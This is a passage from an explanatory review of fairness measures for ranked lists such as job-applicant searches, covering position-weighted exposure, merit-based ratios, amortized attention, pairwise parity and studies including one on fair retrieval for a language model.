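All of these results depend on the position weights. If attention halves at each step down the list, so that the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, the women in the close list have one-eighth of the men's exposure.

| Assumed attention | Ratio, close list | Ratio, alternating list |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all six places | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic weights | 0.55 | 0.75 |
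| Halves at each step | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| First three places only, equally | 0 | 0.5 |

The direction of the bias can change too. In the order man, woman, woman, woman, man, man, the women get 0.90 times the men's exposure with logarithmic weights and 0.8 times if attention halves at each position. But if the employer reads the first four applications with equal care and then stops, the women get three times the men's exposure. Sapiezynski and colleagues found a similar reversal in Google results for "medicare reform". The page leaned left for someone who read all of it, because nearly all the results came from sources popular with Democrats, but it leaned right for someone who read mainly the first result, which came from a strongly conservative outlet.

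They object that logarithmic weights fall too slowly in long lists. In a list of 100, the last eight results together get more weight than the first one, but people using a search engine are unlikely to divide their attention that way. They prefer a curve whose steepness the auditor can set to suit the service.

Their own test is to look for any attention curve that would make a list fair, then consider whether real users could plausibly behave that way. They tried it on 412 lists from a résumé search engine, each with at least 100 candidates. For 8% of the lists, no curve brought women's share of attention within one standard error of their share of the list. With a margin of two standard errors, every list passed. The overall pattern is more informative than these pass rates, because under every curve they tried, women got less than their share of attention more often than men did.

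### Where people actually look

Whether the curve is steep or flat, exposure still depends only on position. Sarvi and colleagues tested this assumption by using webcams to track the eyes of 40 university students and staff as they looked at search results. On an ordinary page of smartphones, attention fell from top to bottom. The researchers then made the third phone stand out with more details, a higher price and coloured tags. It drew the most attention, people tended to look at it first, and the phones above it got less attention than before. In a list of research papers, the fourth paper had an unusual thumbnail and many stars. It also drew the most attention, though it changed the reading order less.

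The study used only a few pages and 40 people, too few to estimate how large this effect usually is. *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search* (2025) found that the effect spreads to neighbouring products. When the product in position 13 had an unusual image, people first looked at it and its immediate neighbours after about 26 seconds on average, compared with 37 seconds for products further away. A job applicant's exposure may therefore depend partly on who is listed next to them, which no set of position weights can represent.

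To remedy this, Sarvi and colleagues add a penalty to the linear program for placing standout items near the top. In one collection of research papers, this cut the average number of standout items in the top ten from 1.04 to 0.18 without reducing search quality. However, they defined "standout" by citation counts and didn't test whether the new lists changed where people looked.

Exposure also depends on page layout. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) applies AWRF to products arranged in a grid, where the weights have to reflect how people browse that layout rather than a single column.

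The weights are also hard to determine from records of user behaviour. On a platform for short-term work, *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark an item as a favourite in position 16 than in position 1. But the platform hadn't randomised the order, so position may explain only part of the drop.

### Whom people choose

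Job applicants want attention because it can lead to a job. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether a fairer order changes whom people pick. They recruited 1,079 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to act as employers. Each saw a list of ten workers for each of three jobs (help with moving house, event staffing and shopping) and chose four from each list in order of preference.

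The workers came from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and the researchers had looked for lists with most of the women in the bottom half. Participants saw TaskRabbit's order, a random order, or a "fair" order from the LinkedIn re-ranking algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues later tried on chess players. The fair order always put the women in second, fourth and sixth place.

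With logarithmic weights, the women's average exposure in TaskRabbit's three lists was between 0.58 and 0.70 times the men's. In the fair order it was 1.06 times the men's, and a random order gives exact parity on average. The experiment therefore shows the effect of raising women's exposure from well below parity to parity or slightly above. The table gives the percentage of chosen workers who were women.

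| Job and choice | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

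The fair order brought women's share of first choices close to 30%, their share of the lists. Their share of all four choices together rose much less, by 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points. The order matters most to an employer with a single vacancy, who would hire only the first choice.

Equal exposure did not produce equal results in every list, though, evidently because people considered the profiles as well as the order. In one list, most of the men had completed far more jobs than the women. Under the fair order, these women got only 12% to 17% of first choices. In another list, hardly anyone had much experience, and the women had good reviews and reliability ratings. Women in that list got 53% to 61% of first choices from the same three positions.

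Sühr and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sexes swapped, so that men were the minority. The fair order helped the men too, raising their share of first choices for moving jobs from 17.3% to 25.8%.

The participants were not real employers. They saw all ten workers on one page without scrolling, which probably weakened the effect of position. But the instructions told them that an algorithm had ranked the workers partly by how likely they were to be hired and do the job well, which gave them a reason to trust the order.

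*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the Danish job site Jobindex, also suggests that a group's share of attention can differ from its share of selections. When recruiters searched for candidates by hand, women were under-represented among the people they viewed and clicked on, but less so among those they contacted. In the last two months of data, the contacted group was almost evenly balanced between women and men. The study didn't vary the order of candidates, so it can't show how much position contributed.

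### When a language model reads the list

Many ranked lists now go to a language model instead of a person. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and passes the top results to a model, which uses them to write an answer. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) tested whether fairer rankings lead to fairer answers.

The collection had 4,800 Wikipedia biographies from 48 fields, half of them of women. The prompts asked for role models or influential people in a field. For each prompt, the software chose five biographies from 50 candidates and gave the model, gpt-4o-mini, the first 100 words of each. Tikoo compared four ranking methods in 80 trials each:

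| Ranking method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random, favouring relevance | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| About half women, by count | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Random, steered towards equal exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Utility here measures how many people in the answer the model cited correctly from the biographies. The last method keeps a running total of women's exposure as it fills the five places, and raises or lowers their chance of getting the next place. It came closest to equal exposure but had the lowest utility. The counting method aimed to balance the number of women and men in the five places, regardless of position. With logarithmic weights, two women in the last two places get 28% of the exposure. Women averaged 29% under the counting method, which suggests that the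 women it added were often near the bottom.

Tikoo concludes that bias in the answers comes mainly from the ranking, since the women's share of citations rose and fell with their share of exposure. The ranking matters because the model can't cite a biography it never receives, but the results don't show that position within the five matters. Some prompts asked for five people, so the model could name everyone in the five biographies it was given. Its citations would then follow the number of women in the five, whatever their order.

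Exposure also works differently for a model than for a human reader. A person may stop reading after two results, and position weights roughly approximate that habit. The model receives all five excerpts at once, while the biography in sixth place gets no exposure. Even so, the study appears to use the same logarithmic weights as studies of human readers. The highest share of exposure it reports for women, 72.27%, is exactly what those weights give to the first three of five places.

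*CITECHOICE* (2026) measured how much position affects a model's citations. In ordinary use, the model's citation rate fell by 42.3 percentage points from rank 1 to rank 5. When the researchers replayed searches and moved a document above its competitor, its citation rate rose by only 7.9 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate set of 56 pairs, swapping the two documents made no difference on average (margin of error ±5.4 points). Most of the original gap probably arose because the better documents were already at the top. If other models behave the same way, a count of the women among the documents a model receives may describe their exposure better than position weights do.

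## Exposure in proportion to merit

Parity reduces the ranking's usefulness to the employer far more in the wide list than in the close list because it doesn't depend on the scores. A merit-based measure takes them into account by comparing the exposure people get with their merit. Nobody can observe merit directly, so researchers usually use the estimated relevance score instead.

### Exposure per unit of merit

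Singh and Joachims divide each group's average exposure by its average merit, then compare the groups:

disparate treatment ratio = (men's average exposure / men's average merit) ÷ (women's average exposure / women's average merit)

A ratio of 1 means both groups get the same exposure per unit of merit, and a higher ratio means the men get more. For the close list, the ratio is (0.710 / 0.81) ÷ (0.391 / 0.78) = 1.75. The women's scores are about 4% lower than the men's, but their exposure is 45% lower.

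The disparate impact ratio has the same form, with expected clicks in place of exposure. Singh and Joachims assume that employers click on the applicants they look at and find relevant, so expected clicks equal exposure times relevance.

| | Close list | Wide list | Alternating list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exposure, men to women | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
| Disparate treatment ratio | 1.75 | 0.045 | 1.14 |
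| Disparate impact ratio | 1.82 | 1.76 | 1.37 |

The two ratios give nearly the same result on the close list but opposite results on the wide list, where the women get far too much exposure by the treatment ratio and too little by the impact ratio. They differ because clicks already depend on merit, so dividing a group's clicks by its merit leaves its average exposure, weighted toward its higher scorers. An impact ratio of 1 therefore requires roughly equal exposure for the two groups, even if one of them is almost irrelevant to the employer.

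Singh and Joachims added each ratio as a condition in the linear program they had used for parity. For the six applicants, the treatment condition leads to almost the same solution as parity did. One way to meet the treatment condition is to put a man first in each pair with probability 0.57 instead of 0.5. In their experiment with 25 news articles, the ordinary ranking was already almost fair to the two sources by the treatment ratio, so adding the condition lowered the ranking's quality very little. The impact condition lowered it more, but less than parity did.

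"Disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" don't have their legal meanings here. In US employment law, disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact is harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice that the employer can't justify. Singh and Joachims took the word "treatment" from research that compares recommendations to medical treatments, with the user's click as the effect, so a treatment ratio of 1.75 is not evidence of intent.

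The four-fifths rule, American regulators' usual rule of thumb for disparate impact, compares selection rates, not exposure. It flags a group whose rate is below 80% of the highest group's. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which describes an audit of hiring software, treats this comparison as a separate calculation. The audit changes candidates' demographic details, checks who stays on the shortlist, and applies the four-fifths ratio to the result.

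### A scale with a meaningful zero

A treatment ratio of 0.045 for the wide list means the women get 22 times as much exposure per unit of merit as the men, although they hold the bottom three places. No order can correct this, because exposure in exact proportion to merit would give the men 40.5 times as much as the women, and the most they can get in a list of six is 1.82 times as much. Singh and Joachims point out that a solution exists only if the ratio between the groups' merits lies within the range of exposure ratios that the list allows, here 0.55 to 1.82. They suggest adding items to the list, which widens the range.

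Adding 1 to every score in the wide list gives the men 1.82, 1.81 and 1.80 and the women 1.03, 1.02 and 1.01. The order of the applicants and the gaps between their scores stay the same, but the treatment ratio becomes (0.710 / 1.81) ÷ (0.391 / 1.02) = 1.02, which looks like almost perfect fairness.

The ratio therefore makes sense only on a scale whose zero means no merit, so that a score of 0.8 stands for twice the merit of 0.4. A probability of relevance has such a zero, but a grade from 1 to 5 does not. If the men's average grade is 4 and the women's is 2, the men deserve twice the exposure. If the same grades are numbered from 0 to 4, the averages become 3 and 1, and the men deserve three times as much. A score from 0 to 100 starts at zero, but a candidate with 80 doesn't necessarily have twice the merit of one with 40.

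The problem affects Singh and Joachims's own experiment with news articles, in which they took readers' ratings from 1 to 5 and divided them by 5. The lowest possible rating therefore counted as a merit of about 0.2. If they had subtracted 1 first, it would have counted as 0, and the ranking might no longer have looked almost fair.

### Balancing attention over many searches

Biega and colleagues call their standard for individuals, attention in proportion to relevance, equity of attention. One ranking can hardly ever achieve this, so they add up attention and relevance over a series of rankings and measure what is left:

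unfairness = Σᵢ | Aᵢ − Rᵢ |

Aᵢ is the total attention that person i has received so far, and Rᵢ is the person's total relevance. Within each ranking, attention and relevance are each scaled to add up to 1.

In the close list, with logarithmic weights, the first man has 17.2% of the relevance and gets 30.3% of the attention, while the last woman has 16.1% and gets 10.8%. The third man also gets less than his share, 15.1% against 16.8%. The six applicants' gaps between relevance and attention add up to 0.30. Over six searches, the total grows to 1.82 if the list stays the same, but it is only 0.11 if each applicant holds each position once.

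In a real system, future searches are unknown, so Biega and colleagues' software works on one search at a time. It chooses the order that brings the totals closest together while keeping the ranking's quality above a set fraction of the original ranking's quality.

They tested their method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, between 1,728 and 4,529 per city, using guests' ratings as the relevance scores. In one set of tests, they repeated the same search 20,000 times and assumed that the first listing got all the attention. When they always sorted by rating, unfairness rose by the same amount with every search. When their method could reorder the listings with no limit on the loss of quality, unfairness did not grow significantly, and it fell close to zero each time every listing had had a turn at the top.

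Stricter limits on quality generally meant more unfairness, but many listings had equal ratings and could change places without lowering quality. When the searches used seven different ratings in turn, such as cleanliness and location, the method worked very well even when no loss of quality was allowed. It failed on an artificial list in which relevance fell exponentially, where a quality limit of 50% or more left the original order unchanged. The tests used a formula to calculate attention, so they don't show how real guests would respond.

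The unfairness score can also be hard to interpret. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) examines a version that averages the gaps. It gives an example in which four items have relevance 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the first position gets all the attention. The lowest achievable score is 0.2, even over many rankings, and the highest is 0.7. An auditor who expects a range from 0 to 1 would mistake the fairest possible system's 0.2 for unfairness that could be removed.

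Two applicants may receive the same average attention even if one is always in the middle of the list and the other alternates between the top and the bottom. *Examining Distribution-based Amortized Fair Ranking* therefore compares whole distributions of attention instead of averages.

Even exposure in exact proportion to merit may not give people what they need from a service. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) describes an algorithm for services that match people with each other, which boosts under-exposed users more the longer their shortfall lasts. The paper argues that a fair share of exposure keeps users on the service only if it happens to match the amount they need to stay.

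### Equal exposure for equal grades

Another drawback of adding up attention across different searches is that a system could make up for an applicant's missing exposure by showing them in searches for jobs that don't suit them. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, therefore judge each search separately. Expected exposure is the average attention an item gets when people repeat a search and the system varies the order. Their principle is that items of the same relevance grade should have the same expected exposure.

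To find the target for each item, they imagine a system that knows every grade. It always puts higher grades above lower ones and shuffles the items within each grade. The measure is the squared distance between the actual exposures, e, and the targets, t:

Σᵢ (eᵢ − tᵢ)² = Σᵢ eᵢ² − 2 Σᵢ eᵢtᵢ + Σᵢ tᵢ²

The first term, disparity, is large when a few items get most of the exposure. The second, relevance, is larger when relevant items get more exposure. The third is fixed for any given search. A fixed order with every relevant item on top does well on relevance but badly on disparity, and a complete shuffle does the reverse.

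Suppose there are two grades, relevant and not relevant. In the close list, all six applicants are relevant, so each should get an exposure of 0.551. The distance for the fixed order is 0.29. In the wide list, only the men are relevant, so each man's target is 0.710 and each woman's is 0.391. The distance for the fixed order is 0.14, and the system can bring it to zero by shuffling the men among themselves and the women among themselves, which leaves the women at the bottom. Adding 1 to every score changes none of this if the boundary between the grades also moves up by 1.

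The result depends on how fine the grades are. If every distinct score counts as a separate grade, each applicant's target is the weight of their place in the sorted list, so the distance is zero for any list sorted by score, including the close list. A list sorted by score violates the principle only when someone has decided that some gaps in score are too small to count.

In their main experiment, Diaz and colleagues randomised the order of 440 sets of results from a 2004 competition for search systems, and of the output of two film recommenders. They used two methods, drawing items with probabilities based on their scores and swapping random pairs. With both methods, less disparity meant less relevance, but drawing by score kept more relevance at every level of disparity. They then trained ranking models on a collection of 10,000 searches. The usual training objectives gave an average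 of 0.229 for the area under the curve that plots relevance against disparity, and training directly for expected exposure gave 0.238, a modest gain of 3.9%.

According to the *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), the organisers of this shared test used expected exposure to judge how fairly search systems treated document authors. They assumed that readers may stop once they find a relevant document, so an author's exposure depended on which documents ranked above theirs as well as on its position.

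### Scores at face value

All these measures depend on the scores being right. Suppose three male and three female applicants all have a true merit of 0.8, but a faulty model scores the men 0.8 and the women 0.4. Suppose also that each position gets half the attention of the one above it. The order man, woman, man, woman, man, woman then gives the women exactly half the men's exposure. Since their scores are also half the men's, the treatment ratio is a perfect 1, but it would be 2 if calculated with true merit.

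In a list of six with logarithmic weights, the women always get more than half the men's exposure. If all three women are at the bottom, the treatment ratio is 0.91. An auditor who trusts the scores would conclude that the women get slightly too much exposure, and a system that corrects its rankings by this measure would not move them up. But a comparison of average exposure would show the women far behind.

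Singh and Joachims assume throughout that they know the true relevance, but note that estimates may be biased in practice. Biega and colleagues assume that the system's scores are proportional to true relevance. They suggest equal attention for everyone if there is reason to suspect bias and no reliable way to correct it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* says that ranking algorithms "conflate prejudice with merit" when they treat biased judgments as unbiased measurements.

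*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) considers lists where an eye-catching item draws more attention than its position would suggest. Many systems estimate relevance from clicks, adjusting for an estimate of the attention each item received. If that estimate is too low, the system overestimates the item's relevance and may then give it even more exposure. The paper's method avoids the problem by choosing a mix of rankings that seldom includes such lists. In the paper's tests, this reduced neither usefulness nor measured fairness.

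### Relevance as a stand-in for merit

Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, ask whether relevance scores are a suitable basis for allocating exposure. Information retrieval developed relevance to help searchers find what they want, and they suspect that fairness researchers adopted it for convenience. On a hiring site, relevance estimated from clicks reflects what employers respond to, but a job seeker might define a worthwhile match differently.

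They set out five criteria that a score should meet before anyone uses it to share out exposure, and tested them in a simulation:

| Criterion | Requirement | Result on all three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Items with more true merit get higher scores | Met on average |
| Consistency | Scores settle down as training continues | Met |
| Stability | Repeated training runs give similar scores | Met |
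| Comparability | Ratios between scores match ratios between true merits | Failed for individual items, met for group averages |
| Availability | Every item has an unbiased score | Failed |

Balagopalan and colleagues used three datasets of 50,000 items each. Two were artificial, and the third consisted of Wikipedia articles for a single search. Simulated users looked mostly at the top of the list and clicked mainly on relevant items. A model then learned to predict relevance from the clicks, with a correction for position. The researchers ran this process ten times on each dataset and compared the predictions with the true labels.

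Comparability matters most for exposure in proportion to merit, because it relies on ratios between scores. For individual items, the rank correlation between predicted and true relevance was 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27 in the three datasets, below the threshold of 0.3 that Balagopalan and colleagues had chosen. Rank correlation measures only how similarly two sets of scores order the items, so scores with entirely wrong ratios could pass even this lenient test.

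The two results that look clearest are less informative. In the artificial datasets, both groups had the same average relevance by design, and the simulated users were not prejudiced against either. The good result for group averages therefore can't show what would happen if employers clicked less often on women than on equally qualified men. Every item received a score, but the availability test was almost certain to fail because it compared the distribution of continuous predictions with the distribution of labels that had at most five grades.

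The errors had little effect on the treatment ratio between groups. The ratio was 0.942 with true relevance and 0.953 with predicted relevance for the Wikipedia articles, and 2.180 and 2.210 for one of the artificial datasets. The differences were statistically significant when Balagopalan and colleagues compared the same training runs. When they varied the group sizes in the artificial data, the error ranged from about −0.10 to 0.12, and at some sizes the system looked fairer than it was.

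### Using merit only to compare

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, by Singh, Kempe and Joachims, avoids the problem of ratios by using merit only to decide who is better than whom. It treats grades, test scores and reviews as imperfect evidence of that order. From this evidence, the system works out a probability distribution for everyone's merit. If an applicant has a probability p of being among the best k, a fair system must place the applicant in the top k with probability at least p. A weaker version requires only a fraction of p, for employers who want a more useful ranking.

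Suppose two applicants, A and B, have average grades of 3.9 and 3.8, and each grade is an unbiased estimate of merit with an independent, normally distributed error. The uncertainty rule ranks A first with a probability equal to the probability that A is better. The table compares this rule with exposure in proportion to grades, using logarithmic weights.

| Standard deviation of each error | A's chance of first place, uncertainty rule | A's chance of first place, exposure in proportion to grades |
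|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 53% |
| 0 | 100% | 53% |

The uncertainty rule doesn't require merit values to have a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every value or stretching the scale doesn't change who is better, so the rule gives the same results.

But under this rule, the winner-take-all ranking that Singh and Joachims questioned in 2018 is unfair only if the winner's tiny advantage may not be real. If the employer is sure that A is better, A can come first every time, no matter how small the gap.

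Under the uncertainty rule, the size of a gap in merit doesn't affect exposure. Suppose A has a known merit of 1, while B has a 1% chance of having a merit of 1,000 and otherwise has a merit of 0. B's expected merit is 10, so sorting by expected merit always puts B first. The uncertainty rule allows B to come first only 1% of the time, because B has only a 1% chance of having more merit than A. Singh, Kempe and Joachims say that an agency that wants to fund risky research should change its definition of merit, for example to the probability of producing a breakthrough.

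A simple way to satisfy the rule is to draw one plausible merit value for each applicant from the distribution and rank the applicants by those values. With film ratings, this lowered ranking quality by less than one percentage point in the main tests and by at most 2% in the most extreme ones. The researchers also tried it at a computer science conference in 2020, where 213 people received papers sorted by estimated relevance and 248 received randomised lists. Randomising roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure.

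People in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations on average. Those with randomised lists read fewer abstracts, 2.7 compared with 3.7, but bookmarked more papers. None of the differences were statistically significant. With so few people, the experiment can't rule out that randomised lists serve readers meaningfully worse.

The rule may also give employers a reason to learn more about people they know little about. In one of the paper's examples, a job site recommends one person for a vacancy. It knows that a majority-group candidate has a merit of 1, and that one of n minority candidates is slightly better while the rest have no merit, but it can't tell which one is better. Sorting by expected merit always selects the majority candidate. The uncertainty rule instead gives each minority candidate a 1/n chance, because the majority candidate is certainly not the best. With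 ten minority candidates, the site's expected benefit falls from 1 to about 0.1 until it finds out who the good one is.

None of this helps if the distribution itself is wrong. The faulty model described earlier gives women with a true merit of 0.8 a score of 0.4. If the model's distributions are centred on its scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, one of these women ranks above a man of equal merit about 0.2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3, she ranks above him about 17% of the time, still far from the 50% she deserves.

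*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* concedes that a distribution biased against a group leads to unfair rankings, but argues that such judgments belong in the distribution because other people can inspect and dispute them there. For example, an admissions officer may believe that private tutoring raises rich applicants' test scores above their real ability. The paper recommends that the officer state how likely each level of ability is, given an applicant's score and family wealth, instead of subtracting an arbitrary number of points. To do this well, the officer needs evidence of how much tutoring raises scores, and the order of the applicants can't provide it.

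## Pairwise comparisons, and whether the measures agree

Counts of women near the top need cut-offs, exposure needs position weights, and exposure per unit of merit needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Pairwise parity needs none of these. An auditor takes every possible pair of one woman and one man and works out how often the woman ranks higher:

pairwise share = pairs in which the woman ranks higher / all pairs of one woman and one man

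Parity means a share of one half, which is also the average for a random order.

Three women and three men make nine pairs. The women win none of them in either the close list or the wide list. In the alternating list they win three, because the woman in second place ranks above the men in third and fifth, and the woman in fourth ranks above the man in fifth. Nine pairs can't be split evenly, so the closest a fixed order can get to parity is four or five wins. In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) subtract the losses from the wins and divide by the number of pairs. On their scale, which runs from −1 to 1 with parity at 0, the close list gets −1 and the alternating list −0.33.

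Pairwise parity can contradict exposure because it counts a win at the bottom of the list as much as a win at the top. In the order man, woman, woman, woman, man, man, the women are well ahead by pairs, winning six of the nine, but get only 0.90 times the men's average exposure. If an employer hires the first person on the list, exposure is the better measure, since ranking above the men in fifth and sixth place does the women no good.

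The measure also requires a ranking of the whole pool. If a site shows ten of its 10,000 applicants and the only woman among the ten ranks first, she wins all nine of her pairs, however many women the site left out.

### Counting only the mistakes

Pairwise parity ignores who ought to rank higher, while error-based versions count only pairs in which one person should rank above the other. Beutel and colleagues proposed an early error-based version in 2019, for recommender systems. Across all pairs of a relevant woman and an irrelevant man, the auditor calculates how often the woman ranks higher. The rate should match how often relevant men rank above irrelevant women. If all six applicants count as relevant, as they might in the close list, there are no such pairs to measure.

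In *FARE*, Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner (2019) assume that the auditor knows the true order of everyone, so every pair has a correct order. They define three numbers for each group and call a ranking fair when the groups' numbers are similar. In their example, the true order of four colleges is A, B, C, D, and a model moves D up to second place. B and D form one group, and A and C form the other.

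| Measure | What it counts | B and D | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank parity | Mixed pairs the group wins | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Rank equality | Mixed pairs the group wins wrongly | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Rank calibration | Wrongly ordered pairs among all pairs with a member of the group | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The model's ranking passes on parity but fails on rank equality and calibration. It wrongly put D above C, which gives the group containing B and D a rank equality error. It also wrongly put D above B, which counts only towards that group's calibration error. These two measures compare errors between groups, so a model can pass by being equally bad for both. A ranking that exactly reverses the true order has a calibration error of 1 for each group and counts as fair.

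Kuhlman and colleagues then checked what happens to errors when a system re-ranks people for parity. They used the COMPAS records and a German dataset of people ranked by creditworthiness, and re-ranked the top 100 or the top 1,000 with FA\*IR. They measured the gap between the groups in overlapping windows down the list and averaged the results.

| Ranking and protected group | Parity gap, before and after | Equality gap, before and after |
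|---|---|---|
| Credit, under 25 | 0.25 → 0.03 | 0 → 0.27 |
| Credit, under 35 | 0.17 → 0.04 | 0 → 0.40 |
| Credit, women | 0.33 → 0.08 | 0 → 0.28 |
| COMPAS, black defendants | 0.09 → 0.02 | 0 → 0.04 |
| COMPAS, men | 0.13 → 0.02 | 0 → 0.03 |

The zeros arise because the researchers treated the original order as the true one, so it had no errors by definition and every change to it counted as an error. The results therefore don't establish a direct trade of one kind of fairness for another. If the credit scores underrated young people, part of the 0.27 is a correction. Kuhlman and colleagues acknowledge that a truly fair order may not be available for comparison.

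The same problem affects any audit that treats the scores as the truth, because a list sorted by score then has no errors, whatever the scores are. The measure becomes informative when the ranking is compared with outside evidence. Suppose the six applicants' later performance at work puts them in the order man, woman, man, woman, man, woman, but the model had ranked all the men first. The model then ordered three of the nine man-woman pairs wrongly, all in the man's favor. A measure called xAUC applies a similar idea to scores.

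### Age without age groups

Group measures need groups, and traits such as age or income come as numbers. If an auditor divides applicants at 40, a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old fall into different groups, while a 41-year-old and a 64-year-old fall into the same one. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, extend pairwise parity to such traits without dividing them. For age, their measure is

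τ = (pairs with the younger person higher − pairs with the older person higher) / all pairs

fairness = 1 − |τ|

Here τ is the Kendall correlation between age and position. Pairs of people of the same age add nothing to either count. Fairness is 1 when younger people rank higher as often as older people do. Suppose applicants aged 30, 40, 50 and 60 have scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.60 and 0.58. The younger person ranks higher in all six pairs, so fairness is 0.

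To repair a list, the algorithm swaps only neighbours, as in bubble sort. Each swap reverses the order of those two people and no other pair, because everyone else is still above both of them or below both. Each swap therefore changes the difference between the two counts by exactly 2. In the example, the difference goes from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0, so three swaps are enough.

The algorithm can't get stuck before it reaches its target. If the older person came first in every pair of neighbours, ages would fall from top to bottom, and no younger person would rank above an older one. So while the younger still win more pairs, at least one younger person stands directly above an older one, and the algorithm can swap them. Reversing one pair never reduces the difference by more than 2, so the algorithm always reaches its target with the fewest possible reversals, whichever eligible neighbours it swaps.

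But counting swaps doesn't take the scores into account. One possible repair orders the ages 60, 30, 40, 50, and another orders them 40, 60, 30, 50. Both reverse three pairs, but the first moves the lowest scorer to the top. Ferrara and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which adds up the score gaps of the reversed pairs. The total is 0.64 for the first repair and 0.36 for the second. This version always swaps the eligible neighbours with the smallest gap, which here leads to the second repair.

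The algorithm doesn't always find the smallest repair. Ferrara and colleagues replaced the scores with whole numbers in rank order and checked 699,282 cases with three to nine people. The algorithm's repair was at most 1.46 times the size of the smallest one. In 542 larger cases, with up to 100 people, the highest ratio was 1.31. They conjecture that the ratio always stays below 2 for such scores but haven't proved it.

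Weighting by score gap changes which pairs the algorithm swaps, but not how many. In both the close list and the wide list, the algorithm has to make four swaps for the women to win four of the nine pairs, and the weighted version makes the same four in each. The score gaps it reverses add up to 0.08 in the close list and 3.12 in the wide list, where a woman with a score of 0.03 ends up in first place. An operator who finds that unacceptable has to set a lower fairness target.

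The fairness value is also harder to interpret when the trait has only two values. Perfect fairness still means that each group wins half the mixed pairs, but same-sex pairs stay in the denominator, so the close list gets 0.4 instead of 0. A list of 100 people with ten women, all in the last ten places, gets 0.82. That list would meet a target of 0.8, which would be fairly strict for age.

On four public datasets, the weighted algorithm reached similar fairness at a lower cost than FA\*IR and the LinkedIn algorithm, both of which needed the trait divided into groups. Ferrara and colleagues judged all the methods by their own measures of fairness and cost, which favours their algorithm because they designed it for those measures.

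The measure detects only a steady trend with age. In the repaired list above (40, 60, 30, 50), the youngest and oldest people are in the middle. With four people this hardly matters, but a long list could have middle-aged people at both the top and the bottom and still get a perfect 1.

Ferrara and colleagues also warn that re-ranking on top of a flawed score "may give a misleading impression of fairness". They want users to audit the score itself and check exposure or representation as well. A flawed score can even affect which swaps the weighted repair makes. If a model underrates older applicants, it exaggerates the score gaps between them and the younger people ranked above them. The algorithm favors swaps across smaller gaps, so it tends to avoid the swaps that would correct the model's worst mistakes.

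### What each measure can and cannot do

One way to choose among the measures is to list the properties a good one should have and check which measures have them. Schumacher and colleagues did this for 13 properties and 11 measures, using proofs and tests on artificial and real rankings. The table shows the properties that matter most for interpreting a result. Its "Exposure measures" label covers average exposure, disparate treatment and disparate impact, each as a difference and as a ratio.

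| Property | Measures that have it | Measures that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows which group is worse off | Exposure measures, pairwise parity | rND, rKL, rRD, AWRF |
| Always rewards moving a protected person above someone no more relevant | Exposure measures, pairwise parity | rND, rKL, rRD, AWRF |
| Gives more weight to swaps near the top | Exposure measures | rND, rKL, rRD, AWRF, pairwise parity |
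| Has the same extreme values for lists of any length | Pairwise parity | All the others |
| Has the same extreme values for groups of any size | Pairwise parity | All the others |
| Stays the same when someone shifts or stretches the scores | None of the four measures that use scores | Disparate treatment and impact, as differences and ratios |

The results in the first two rows have the same cause. rND, rKL, rRD and AWRF measure the distance from a target, so they don't show whether a group has more or less than its target. Once women have more than their target share, moving another woman up makes the result worse. In a list of six with one woman, her proportional share of exposure is 16.7%. She gets 10.8% in last place and 30.3% in first place, so AWRF rates last place as fairer because it is closer to the target.

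This may not be a fault, since a parity measure arguably should give a worse score when the protected group gets far more than its share. Schumacher and colleagues also point out that software can optimise a measure directly only if its best value is the highest or lowest possible. A measure that shows direction has its best value in the middle. An auditor can simply report the direction separately.

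AWRF's failure on the third property is more surprising, because it uses the same position weights as the exposure measures. The proof uses an order like that of the alternating list, with a target of 44% of the exposure for the women, who start with 42.9%. Swapping the third and fourth applicants raises their share to 45.0%, about as far above the target as it was below, so AWRF hardly changes. Swapping the fifth and sixth instead raises it to 43.8%, almost exactly on target, so AWRF changes more even though less exposure moves.

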